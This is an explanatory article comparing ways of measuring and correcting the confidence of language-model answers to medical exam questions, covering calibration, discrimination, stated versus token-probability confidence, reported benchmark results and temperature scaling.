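# Uncertainty quantification for language-model outputs in clinical use: temperature scaling, ensembles and conformal prediction compared

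## What does it mean for a medical answer to carry a confidence score?

Uncertainty quantification attaches to a prediction a measure of how far to trust it. For a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to continue a passage piece by piece), the measure can be a number between 0 and 1, a short list of possible answers, or an interval around an estimate. Researchers usually call the number a confidence score. Medical answers need one because a wrong dose or an overlooked drug interaction can be fatal, and a model's errors can be hard to recognize. In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) describe errors that read as plausibly as correct advice and point out that patients often lack the expertise to spot them.

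*What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) includes a sample exam question about a 27-year-old man who has had pain on urination for three days. He recently had unprotected sex. His urine contains white blood cells, but the culture is negative, and he has no sores or rash. The options for the most likely cause are chlamydia, lupus, tuberculosis and syphilis. If a language model correctly picks chlamydia and says it is 90% sure, what would a doctor want that figure to mean?

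A confidence score of 90% on a medical answer might mean that nine in ten of all answers with that score are right, which is called calibration. A doctor with a long list of answers to check may need only discrimination, which means that an answer marked 90% is more likely to be right than one marked 70%, whatever the true rates are. Or the doctor might prefer coverage, where the system gives a shortlist that contains the right diagnosis nine times in ten. A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

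Which meaning of a confidence score matters depends on what the doctor does next. *Navigating Medicine's Uncertainties* (Frost, 2026), an editorial by a general internist, recommends thinking of certainty as a threshold for action, set by the risks of the treatment, the untreated disease and further tests. Suppose treating a patient who has the disease brings a benefit B, and treating one who does not have it does a harm H. Treatment does more good than harm on average when the probability of disease is above H/(H + B). The threshold is 10% if the benefit is nine times the harm, and 50% if the two are equal. This rule works only if the probability is numerically accurate, so it is not enough to know that this patient is likelier to have the disease than the last one.

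### From raw scores to a percentage

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. At each step it computes a raw score, the logit, for every token that could come next. Logits can be any real number, positive or negative. A function called the softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of option $k$ and $K$ is the number of options. Suppose a model gives invented logits of 5.0 for chlamydia, 2.5 for syphilis, 1.0 for tuberculosis and 0.5 for lupus. Their exponentials are about 148.4, 12.2, 2.7 and 1.6, which sum to about 165. Dividing each exponential by this total gives about 0.90, 0.07, 0.02 and 0.01. The largest value, 0.90, is the confidence score reported as "90% sure".

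The formula doesn't include how often such answers are right, so any match between the probabilities and the model's accuracy must come from training or a later correction. The probabilities also depend on which options are listed, because they always add up to 1 across the list. Removing chlamydia while leaving the other three logits unchanged raises the probability of syphilis from 0.07 to 0.74, even though the correct answer is no longer on the list.

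Getting these numbers from a real model requires choosing a prompt and deciding which letters count as answers. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, Mariya (2026) used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the Arabic-oriented Jais-adapted-7B-chat, and kept only the probabilities of the option letters, rescaled to add up to 1. The letters' total probability before rescaling varied with the prompt. In a trial on 50 questions, Qwen put all of its next-token probability on the letters with two prompt endings, but only 26% with another. Jais often answered Arabic questions with an Arabic letter where the scoring expected a Latin one. Counting only Latin letters changed the predicted option on 35% of the Arabic questions, though overall accuracy barely changed.

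A confidence score such as "90% sure" can come from the model's token probabilities, from asking the model for a percentage, or from asking it the same question ten times and counting how often the answers agree. These three methods can give different scores for the same answer.

### The exam questions behind most of the evidence

To check these numbers, researchers need many medical questions with known answers, and they mostly use exam questions. The chlamydia case comes from MedQA, which Jin and colleagues collected from real and mock medical licensing exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. The English part has 12,723 questions, 1,273 of them reserved for testing. Most describe a patient at some length and ask for a diagnosis, a treatment or the next step. Jin and colleagues randomly deleted one wrong option from each English and mainland Chinese question, leaving four.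 Under the softmax formula, this deletion alone raises the probability of every remaining option.

*MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) is larger than MedQA, with 193,155 four-option questions in 21 subjects, taken from mock tests and from India's entrance exams for postgraduate medical training. Its questions are also much shorter, averaging about 13 tokens, compared with 117 in the English part of MedQA. The answers to the official test questions are not public, so researchers often report results on the 4,183 validation questions or a sample of them.

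Models have improved greatly on both MedQA and MedMCQA. The best system that Jin and colleagues tried in 2020 got 36.7% of the English MedQA questions right, and the best in the MedMCQA paper got 47%. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) reports tests from September 2026 in which the top scores were 94.7% on MedQA and 83.8% on MedMCQA. The human-expert reference scores are 87% and 90%, respectively.

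Confidence results from these multiple-choice questions should be applied with care to patients, who do not come with a list of possible answers. When Nananukul and Kejriwal withheld the answer options, the average accuracy of twelve models on MedQA, MedMCQA and a set of board-preparation cases fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. A confidence score computed with the options shown therefore describes how well a model recognises an answer among four.

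The answer keys are also imperfect. Across four benchmarks, all twelve models missed 107 of 3,076 questions, and on 94 of those at least eight models chose the same "wrong" answer. A newer model, asked to audit the 107 keys, judged 65 of them wrong, outdated or ambiguous. No clinician has checked these judgments, so the true error rate could be lower. Even a small error rate matters for high-confidence answers, though. If 2% of keys were wrong, answers given with 99% confidence that were in fact right 99% of the time would score only about 97%, and a perfectly calibrated model would look overconfident.

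### Calibration, discrimination and coverage

The usual definition of calibration comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct, and likewise at every other level of confidence. No finite set of questions can test every level, so researchers sort the answers into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The weighted average of the gaps is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

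$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, and $n$ is the total number of answers. An ECE of 0 is perfect. The result depends somewhat on the bins. *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2025), a comparison of confidence methods on clinical questions, uses 10 bins, and Mariya uses 15. Small samples also add noise. If a bin holds 20 answers whose stated confidence and true accuracy are both 90%, chance can easily produce 17 or 19 correct answers, and either result gives that bin a gap of 0.05 in the sum.

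The standard measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Across all possible pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, it is the share in which the correct answer has the higher score, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Only the order of the scores matters, so halving every score leaves the AUROC unchanged.

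The Brier score puts the two concerns into one number. It is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (c_i - y_i)^2$$

where $c_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$ and $y_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. Some researchers use a version that adds up the squared errors over all the options and runs from 0 to 2, and the two versions are not comparable. Mariya uses the longer one, on which an even spread over four options scores 0.75. Qwen's unadjusted probabilities on MedMCQA scored 0.806, which is worse, even though the model got 56% of the questions right. Its average confidence was 95%, and the squared penalty on its confident mistakes outweighed the credit for its correct answers.

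Coverage applies to sets of answers. If $C(x_i)$ is the set that a system returns for question $x_i$, and $a_i$ is the right answer, then

$$\mathrm{Coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{a_i \in C(x_i)\}$$

which is just the share of questions where the right answer is in the set. A system that returns all four options every time has a coverage of 100% and is no use to anyone. For this reason Testoni and Calixto report coverage together with the average size of the sets. Small sets that often miss the answer point to overconfidence, and large sets that rarely miss it point to excessive caution.

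### Two models, 100 questions

A model can do well on calibration and badly on discrimination, or the reverse, as an invented example shows. Two models each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. Model A gives every answer a confidence of 0.80. Model B gives its 80 right answers 0.99 and its 20 wrong ones 0.85.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| ECE | 0.80 − 0.80 = 0 | 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.178 |
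| AUROC | 1,600 pairs, all tied: 0.5 | 1,600 pairs, all in the right order: 1 |
| Brier score | 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.160 | 0.8 × 0.01² + 0.2 × 0.85² = 0.145 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help find the 20 mistakes. Model B's scores identify every mistake, but the answers it scores at 0.85 are all wrong, so a doctor who read that score as the probability of a correct answer would be badly misled. Good calibration therefore doesn't imply the ability to identify mistakes, or vice versa.

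If every answer scored below 0.90 is sent to a person, that person sees only the 20 errors from Model B but every answer from Model A. If the cut-off is lowered to 0.75, none of Model A's answers are sent, so its errors go unreviewed. Model B's fault is also easier to fix. Anyone with a record of its past answers could relabel 0.99 as 1 and 0.85 as 0, which would reduce the ECE to zero. Relabelling can't separate Model A's right answers from its wrong ones, because they all have the same score.

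Model B has a slightly better (lower) Brier score than Model A. The score is a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for separating right answers from wrong ones, plus a constant set by overall accuracy (here 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16). Model A has no penalty and no credit, so its score is 0.160. Model B has a penalty of 0.145 and the full credit of 0.160, which cancels the constant and leaves a score of 0.145. A Brier score on its own is hard to interpret because models with opposite faults can have similar scores.

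Real models show milder forms of both patterns. After Mariya corrected the Jais model with a fitted temperature, its ECE was only 0.042 in both English and Arabic, but its AUROC was 0.600 in English and 0.579 in Arabic. The corrected confidence was close to the model's low overall accuracy for almost every question, much as in Model A. The highly accurate models of 2026 could also have this problem. A model that gets 94.7% of MedQA right could attach 0.947 to every answer and score a perfect ECE.

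In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto scored each answer by how much a model's answers varied when it was asked the same question repeatedly. Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest model in the study, was closer to Model B, with the best AUROC of the models they compared but some of the worst calibration. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, reports a similar split between methods. A score based on the probability of the answer label was among the best at ranking on 11 of 12 models, but among the worst calibrated on several. The paper recommends choosing a method for its discrimination when the score decides which cases to pass to a person, and for its calibration when clinicians will see the number. That seems right, although a calibrated number that hardly varies from case to case, like Model A's, gives a clinician very little information.

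### Missing knowledge, missing facts and disagreement

Even a score that did well on every measure would leave out the reason for the doubt, which a doctor needs to know. A score of 0.60 can come from quite different situations.

The case may lack a fact needed to answer the question. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) had a physician review sample questions for *Medmarks*, a suite of 30 medical benchmarks. One question, from MedQA, describes a 63-year-old man with chest pain, low blood pressure and a fast, irregular pulse, and asks for the next step in management. It refers to an electrocardiogram that the dataset does not include. Medical knowledge cannot replace the missing tracing, so the sensible response is to ask for it.

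The model may also lack knowledge. Frost gives the example of VEXAS syndrome, an inflammatory disease that physicians first described in 2020. Before then, patients with it met the criteria for other conditions, such as giant cell arteritis. A model trained only on older text could not name the disease, even with a complete patient record. It might spread its probability over the older diagnoses or put most of it on one of them, so missing knowledge does not reliably lower the confidence score.

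Experts sometimes disagree even when they have all the facts and the relevant knowledge exists. Most exam datasets don't show this disagreement because they record a single right answer. The 750 script concordance questions in the Medmarks suite are an exception. Each presents a case, adds a new finding, and asks how much the finding raises or lowers the likelihood of a diagnosis or the support for a test or treatment. Answers earn points according to how many clinicians on a panel chose them. If six of ten panellists chose "more likely", three "no change" and one "much more likely", those answers would earn 1, 0.5 and about 0.17 points. In that case, 60% confidence in "more likely" could accurately reflect how the panel voted, and further reading or testing need not raise it.

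Chance is another source of uncertainty. Frost's example is that nobody can know in advance whether a particular heavy smoker will develop lung cancer. Chance matters a lot in clinics, but less in exam questions with a fixed answer. In *Communicating uncertainties when disclosing diagnostic test results for (Alzheimer's) dementia*, a study of conversations in memory clinics, about half of the clinicians' expressions of uncertainty were about the unpredictable future. Others were about the available evidence, as when a clinician told a patient that "we have too little information yet to determine what is going on".

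A score of 0.60 alone does not show why an answer is uncertain, which matters because the remedy depends on the cause. *Defining and Measuring Diagnostic Uncertainty in Medicine*, a systematic review, lists what doctors do when unsure: take a fuller history, order tests, refer the patient, try a treatment, or wait. A missing tracing calls for a test, while a gap in knowledge calls for a reference work or a specialist. When experts disagree, another test may change nothing, and it is probably better to discuss the choice with the patient.

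Machine-learning researchers have tried to split the number. Their usual terms are epistemic uncertainty, for what more knowledge could remove, and aleatoric uncertainty, for what it could not. The standard method considers many plausible versions of a model, written $\theta$, and measures how spread out their predictions are with entropy, $H$, which is zero when one answer has all the probability:

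$$H\bigl(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y\mid x,\theta)]\bigr) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\bigl[H(p(y\mid x,\theta))\bigr] + I(y;\theta\mid x)$$

The left side is the total uncertainty about the answer $y$ to question $x$. The first term on the right is the average uncertainty within each version (aleatoric), and the last is the disagreement between versions (epistemic). The average probability alone does not show which kind of uncertainty is present. For example, if two versions both give chlamydia a probability of 0.5, the average is 0.5 and all the uncertainty lies within the versions. If one gives it 1 and the other 0, the average is still 0.5, but all the uncertainty is disagreement, which better training might remove.

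When a hospital runs only one version of a language model, the disagreement term is zero by construction, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out. The formula then attributes all the uncertainty to noise, even where the cause is missing knowledge. Running several versions is of limited help. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, cite experiments on image classifiers and other models in which the estimates of noise and missing knowledge were almost perfectly correlated. They also show that researchers disagree about how to define the terms. When one version gives 1 and the other 0, epistemic uncertainty is maximal under some definitions, because the versions contradict each other, and close to zero under others, because only two candidates remain.

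The labels "reducible" and "irreducible" can also change during a consultation. A model that can ask about a missing travel history can reduce the resulting uncertainty, which would be irreducible if it had to answer at once. Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that a conversational system should describe the competing possibilities and what would decide between them, and use bare numbers mainly for communication between machines. Such a description seems more useful to a doctor deciding whether to order another test, though it is much harder to check against an answer key than a number is.

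Most research on medical questions expresses uncertainty as numbers or sets of answers, using three main methods. Temperature scaling divides the logits by a single number, fitted on questions with known answers, to bring the probabilities closer to the model's actual accuracy. An ensemble combines the answers or scores of several models, or of several runs of one model, and treats disagreement among them as a warning. Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of answers, built to contain the right one at a long-run rate the user chooses in advance.

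## Can a model's own probability or stated confidence be trusted on medical questions?

One run of a language model can yield two confidence scores for the same answer. The token probability is the share of probability that the softmax assigns to the letter of the chosen option, and it is part of the calculation that produces that letter. The stated confidence is the figure the model writes when the prompt asks how sure it is. The model generates this figure as text, so it need not match the token probability. On the chlamydia question, a model could assign 0.60 to the right letter and then write that it is 95% sure.

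Anyone who can prompt a model can ask it to state its confidence, but getting its token probabilities requires more access. Researchers who run an open-weight model (one whose parameters are free to download) can read them directly. With a commercial model, they have to use the company's application programming interface (API), which lets other software send questions to the model. An API that offers token probabilities usually returns their natural logarithms, called log probabilities or "logprobs", so a probability of 0.90 appears as about −0.105.

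### Why commercial models often hide token probabilities

The leading companies now mostly withhold log probabilities. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists them among the features that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not support. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, the other GPT-6 models accept requests for them only when reasoning is switched off, which GPT-6.1 Sol does not allow. Google announced log probabilities for Gemini in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*) but later withdrew them. When J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum why Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not return them (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*), the reply was that this was intended for all 3.x models. Anthropic's interface for requests written for OpenAI's software has a log probability field, but *OpenAI SDK compatibility (beta)*, which dates from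 the time of Claude Opus 4.1, lists it as "always empty".

These documents don't give the companies' reasons, but protecting the models from imitation is a likely one. A competitor can train a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one (distillation), and probabilities carry more information than the text alone. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) describes such rich outputs as a potential loss of intellectual property from the provider's point of view. Probabilities can also leak details of the model. The attack in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) was ten times cheaper when the attacker could both adjust the logits and read the log probabilities.

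Reasoning models pose a further problem, because even a visible token probability would mean less. Such a model writes out a chain of reasoning $r$ before it gives its answer $a$ to question $x$. Its overall probability of giving that answer is an average over all the chains it might have written:

$$p(a\mid x) = \sum_r p(r\mid x)\,p(a\mid x,r)$$

The token probability of the final letter is only $p(a\mid x,r)$, the probability of answer $a$ given question $x$ and the one reasoning chain $r$ that the model happened to write. Suppose half of the possible chains conclude that the patient has chlamydia and half that he has syphilis, and each chain then leads to the matching letter with probability 0.99. A user would see 0.99 in either case, even though the model is evenly split. Asking the question repeatedly would reveal the split but take more compute.

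Most of the medical evidence on token probabilities comes from open-weight and older commercial models, while most of the evidence on the newest models concerns stated confidence.

### Which score is better at finding the wrong answers?

The most direct comparison of the two is by Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*. In May and June 2024 they gave 2,522 MedQA questions to nine models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, and two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Phi-3 and Gemma 2. They prompted each model for an answer letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, and recorded the token probability of the letter. They left out Claude and Gemini because the APIs for those models did not provide log probabilities at the time.

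Token probability was clearly better than stated confidence at ranking right answers above wrong ones on all nine models. Its AUROC ranged from 0.71 for Phi-3-Mini to 0.87 for GPT-4o, while that of stated confidence ranged from 0.51, which is close to chance, to 0.70 for the same two models. Nearly all the stated figures were above 80 and in multiples of five, so they did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. With GPT-3.5, 95% of the right answers and 91% of the wrong ones had a stated confidence above the best available cut-off.

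The difference matters if a hospital wants a person to check the doubtful answers. GPT-4o got 89% of the questions right, which leaves about 277 errors. A reviewer using the best cut-off for token probability would check about 710 answers and find 87% of the errors. With the best cut-off for stated confidence, the reviewer would check about 970 and find only 74%. Bentegeac and colleagues seem to have chosen the cut-offs on the same questions they used to measure the results, so both cut-offs would probably do somewhat worse on new questions.

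Token probability ranks answers well here, but a doctor could not take it at face value as the chance that an answer is right. The best cut-off for GPT-4o rounds to 100%, so even an answer at 99% was flagged for checking. Only 66% of the flagged answers were right. All the models tended to be overconfident, with a calibration error of over 40 percentage points for Phi-3-Mini and below 10 for GPT-4o. The two open-weight models that Mariya tested were also strongly overconfident, on both English and Arabic questions.

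GPT-4o's Brier scores were almost equal, at 0.09 for token probability and 0.10 for stated confidence. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.89, the model's overall accuracy, would have scored 0.89 × 0.11, or about 0.098. Neither token probability nor stated confidence did much better than that, though the AUROC shows that token probability carries information about individual answers.

These findings mostly held under different prompts and in other languages, but on questions from mainland China's licensing exam, the AUROC of token probability fell to 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for the smaller Llama. Bentegeac and colleagues suggest that these models saw too little Chinese text in training. A score based on the probability of the whole reply did worse than the probability of the answer letter alone (0.77 against 0.84 for Llama 3.1-70b), probably because most of the reply was a fixed template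 that any model could complete. A free-text diagnosis has no single decisive token, so the results for letters may not apply to it.

### How much does stated confidence change when the answer is wrong?

*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, 2025) tested twelve models from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 655 questions from 2023 licensing exams in internal medicine, obstetrics and gynecology, psychiatry, pediatrics and surgery. Each question was used in its original form and in two rewordings by GPT-4, for a total of 1,965. Since the rewordings test the same knowledge, the evidence is closer to that of 655 questions.

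Stated confidence differed little between right and wrong answers. Omar reports a difference of 0.6 to 5.4 percentage points, depending on the model. The averages in the paper's table vary slightly more, and four models were more confident when wrong. Llama-3-70B was 5.9 points more confident when right, while Qwen2-7B was 1.9 points more confident when wrong. Even GPT-4o's gap of 5.4 points is small compared with the standard deviation of its scores, about 15 points. If those scores roughly followed a bell curve, the AUROC would be about 0.60.

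Overconfidence was less universal than the paper's discussion implies. GPT-4o had an average confidence of 63% and an accuracy of 74%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 70% and 74%. The prompt probably contributed to this because it asked for percentages for all four options, adding up to 100, so any percentage given to another diagnosis lowered the figure for the preferred one. In the study by Bentegeac and colleagues, where the prompt asked only for confidence in the chosen answer, GPT-4o's stated confidence was typically above 80%. The questions also differed, so the prompt may not explain the whole difference. Still, a hospital that changes how it asks for confidence should expect to measure calibration again.

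*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports a more striking case of underconfidence. OpenAI's small gpt-4.1-nano answered 93.5% of 108 medical questions correctly, but its average stated confidence was 78%. The AUROC for its stated confidence was 0.876, far above what the earlier studies found. However, the model got only seven questions wrong, so one or two more errors could change the AUROC a lot.

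*Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from a later generation on 2,000 MedMCQA questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. Each model answered every question and then, in response to a second prompt, rated the proposed answer from 0 to 100. The last column below, added for comparison, shows the ECE each model would have had if it had given every answer a confidence of 100, which equals its error rate.

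| Model | Accuracy | ECE | ECE if always 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 | 0.114 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 | 0.089 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 | 0.114 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 | 0.154 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 | 0.143 |

Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model, but its stated confidence was about as well calibrated as a constant 100% would have been. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much better calibrated. Some of the remaining calibration error is noise from the small samples. A model that was right 90% of the time and always stated 90% confidence would still have an average ECE of about 0.024 on sets of 100 questions. Boie and colleagues did not report an AUROC, so we can't tell from their results whether the confidence of the better-calibrated models was also better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

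Calibration also depended on the subject. Averaged over the six models, the ECE was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were consistently overconfident. Boie and colleagues suggest that the second field has more ambiguous answers, but they did not control for difficulty. A model's overall ECE could therefore mislead a doctor who uses the model mainly in one specialty.

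Good results on written questions about skin don't extend to photographs of it. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) compared three models with dermatologists on their diagnoses and their confidence, rated out of five. Dermatologists agreed with 67% of the diagnoses to which Gemini 3 Flash Preview gave the top rating, and with 47% of those to which GPT-4o-mini did. The models' ratings also barely correlated with the dermatologists' confidence about the same case (0.05 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.08 for Gemini and 0.18 for Claude Sonnet 4.6). A clinic that sent specialists only the cases where the model had low confidence would miss many that specialists found hard.

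*Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* examined AI-written explanations of radiology for patients and found that stated certainty correlated only weakly with accuracy (0.124 at most). Of the answers with the lowest accuracy score, 88% were stated with high confidence. The share was 100% for Grok, 94% for GPT-4o mini and 62% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Measurements on the models of 2026

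Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026) report the most recent medical figures in *Jev in Medicine*. They tested GPT-6 Sol on September 26 and 27, 2026, asking it for a probability for every option and running each set of questions once. MetaMedQA adds questions with no correct medical answer to MedQA. PubMedQA questions are answered yes, no or maybe from a research abstract, and DiagnosisArena uses difficult published cases. The figures below are for medium reasoning, the default setting.

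| Questions | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMedQA (1,373) | 82.7% | 97.3% | 0.146 | 0.801 |
| PubMedQA (500) | 78.2% | 92.3% | 0.141 | 0.732 |
| DiagnosisArena (915) | 82.4% | 90.8% | 0.084 | 0.768 |

GPT-6 Sol's stated confidence ranks answers better than GPT-4o's did in 2024, when the AUROC was 0.70. The questions are different, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but stated confidence no longer seems uninformative. It is still far too high, however: on MetaMedQA, 180 of the 237 errors had a stated confidence of at least 90%, and answers with a confidence between 80% and 90% were right only 41% of the time. A doctor whose threshold for treatment was 75% would act on those answers.

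Only about 93 of the 1,373 answers had a confidence below 90%, but 57 of those were wrong, so a confidence below 90% was a rare but strong warning. Turning the reasoning off changed the AUROC little. It rose slightly on MetaMedQA, to 0.818, and fell on DiagnosisArena, to 0.728.

Two features of the questions make GPT-6 Sol look worse than it would on ordinary exam questions. For 162 MetaMedQA questions, the correct response was that the question could not be answered, and the model chose it 8.6% of the time. Its other responses to these questions account for about 148 of its 237 errors. On PubMedQA, a single human annotator agreed with the reference answer 78.0% of the time, almost exactly the model's accuracy, so some of the model's apparent overconfidence there may reflect disagreement about the right answer. Neither feature explains the overconfidence on DiagnosisArena, where the model's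 average confidence was 8.4 percentage points above its accuracy.

No one seems to have published comparable medical measurements for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or Google's Gemini 4 families by early December 2026. The nearest evidence is about their predecessors and is not medical. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 questions on spatial reasoning, arithmetic, exact words in well-known books, and facts that no model could know. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores (lower is better), both 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer's 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than the 0.1875 that a model would have scored by guessing at random and always giving a confidence of 25%. Flash-Lite was among the newest models in the test, so its release date would have been a poor guide to its calibration.

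### Why are models overconfident?

The most common explanation is training on human preferences. Companies turn a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into an assistant by training it on examples of good replies, and then often on people's choices between pairs of replies. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices, and the assistant is trained to write replies that the reward model scores highly. If people prefer replies that sound sure, or if the reward model gives such replies higher scores whether or not they are correct, the assistant learns to sound sure.

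Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested part of this explanation in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They compared the base and assistant versions of six open-weight models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. The average ECE of token probabilities rose from about 0.06 in the base models to 0.22 in the assistants in their usual chat format. Most of the increase came from the training and only a little from the format. This is good evidence that the further training worsens the calibration of token probabilities. It doesn't show that human preferences are the cause, because the comparison covers all the steps between the base model and the assistant. The paper cites other research that points to training on examples and to machine-written training data.

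The same experiment gave a different result for stated confidence. When the researchers asked for a percentage for each option separately, the average ECE was 0.39 in the base models and 0.61 in the assistants. The later training increased the error, but most of it was already there. None of the medical studies compares a model before and after this training, but they show that calibration can differ a lot between heavily trained assistants, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to GPT-4o, and that gpt-4.1-nano was underconfident. If preference training pushes models towards overconfidence, some companies' methods must offset it.

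Imitation of human speech could explain why the base models' stated confidence was already poor. People tend to exaggerate their confidence and give it in round numbers, such as "I'm 95% sure", and models learn from what people write. The multiples of five between 80 and 100 that Bentegeac and colleagues observed fit this explanation well. It explains token probabilities less well, because people don't write down the probability of an answer letter for models to copy.

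Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose another cause of overconfidence, which they call ownership bias. When they showed models the same answer either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message, stated confidence averaged 18 percentage points higher for the model's "own" answer. The effect ranged from 1.5 points for the larger Llama to 35 for the larger Qwen. They recommend presenting the answer as the user's when asking for a confidence score. Boie and colleagues' second prompt seems to have done roughly this, since it included the answer as a proposal to be rated. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 were still clearly overconfident, so the remedy is at best partial for these models. A proper test on medical questions would show the same model the same answers in both ways.

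Weak models may also be overconfident because they lack the knowledge needed to detect their mistakes. Larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones in the study by Bentegeac and colleagues, within the GPT-5 family tested by Boie and colleagues, and within each family in ConfidenceBench. Higher accuracy alone explains some of this. If every model gives a confidence of about 95%, one that is right 90% of the time will look better calibrated than one that is right 60% of the time, even if neither model's confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC is better evidence because it ignores the overall level of confidence, and Bentegeac and colleagues found that it also rose with accuracy, for both kinds of score. But greater ability is not enough to prevent overconfidence, as GPT-6 Sol's average confidence of 97% on MetaMedQA shows.

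If training causes much of the problem, training for calibration should help. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho's study tests this mainly with Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that writes no text and only assigns probabilities to a list of options. Its developer trained it to make those probabilities match how often it is right. On MetaMedQA, Jev's ECE was 0.063, less than half of GPT-6 Sol's. The two models were equal on PubMedQA at 0.141, and Jev was worse on DiagnosisArena, at 0.105 against 0.084. Jev's average confidence exceeded its accuracy on every set of questions. Its better calibration on MetaMedQA would not let a hospital safely accept more answers, since about 94% of the most confident half of each model's answers were right.

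## What does temperature scaling repair, and what does it leave broken?

Token probabilities rank medical answers fairly well, but they are usually too high. Temperature scaling corrects this by dividing every logit by one number, the temperature $T$, before applying the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ the probabilities don't change. Raising the temperature above 1 spreads the probability more evenly, until each of four options has close to 0.25. Lowering it below 1 concentrates the probability on the leading option.

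Temperature scaling uses the same formula as the temperature setting that makes generated text more random. That setting affects which tokens the model picks as it writes, and users adjust it by trial and error. The calibration temperature is instead fitted on questions with known answers, and it changes only the confidence reported for an answer the model has already chosen. Raising the generation temperature is no substitute for calibration. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), models still preferred emphatic phrases to hedged ones at the maximum setting.

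### Fitting the temperature

Suppose a model gives four options logits of 6, 3, 1 and 0.

| Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.08 |

To find the right temperature, researchers take $n$ questions with known answers and minimise the negative log-likelihood:

$$\hat{T} = \arg\min_{T>0}\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{i,a_i}(T)$$

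Here $p_{i,a_i}(T)$ is the scaled probability of the right answer $a_i$ to question $i$. A right answer with a probability of 0.94 adds about 0.06 to the sum, while one with a probability of 0.05 adds about 3, so confident mistakes increase the sum a lot.

In a hypothetical set of ten questions that all have the logits in the table, the first option is right on six, the second on two, and the third and fourth on one each. The average penalty is 1.76 at $T = 1$, 1.09 at $T = 3$ and 1.23 at $T = 10$. It is lowest very close to $T = 3$, where the model's confidence of 0.59 nearly matches its accuracy of 60%. Giving every option a probability of 0.25 would give a penalty of 1.39, so the original probabilities, at $T = 1$, scored worse than treating all four options as equally likely.

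Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number, so the largest logit stays the largest. The model's answers therefore don't change, and its accuracy can't improve. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of the logits that never changes an answer.

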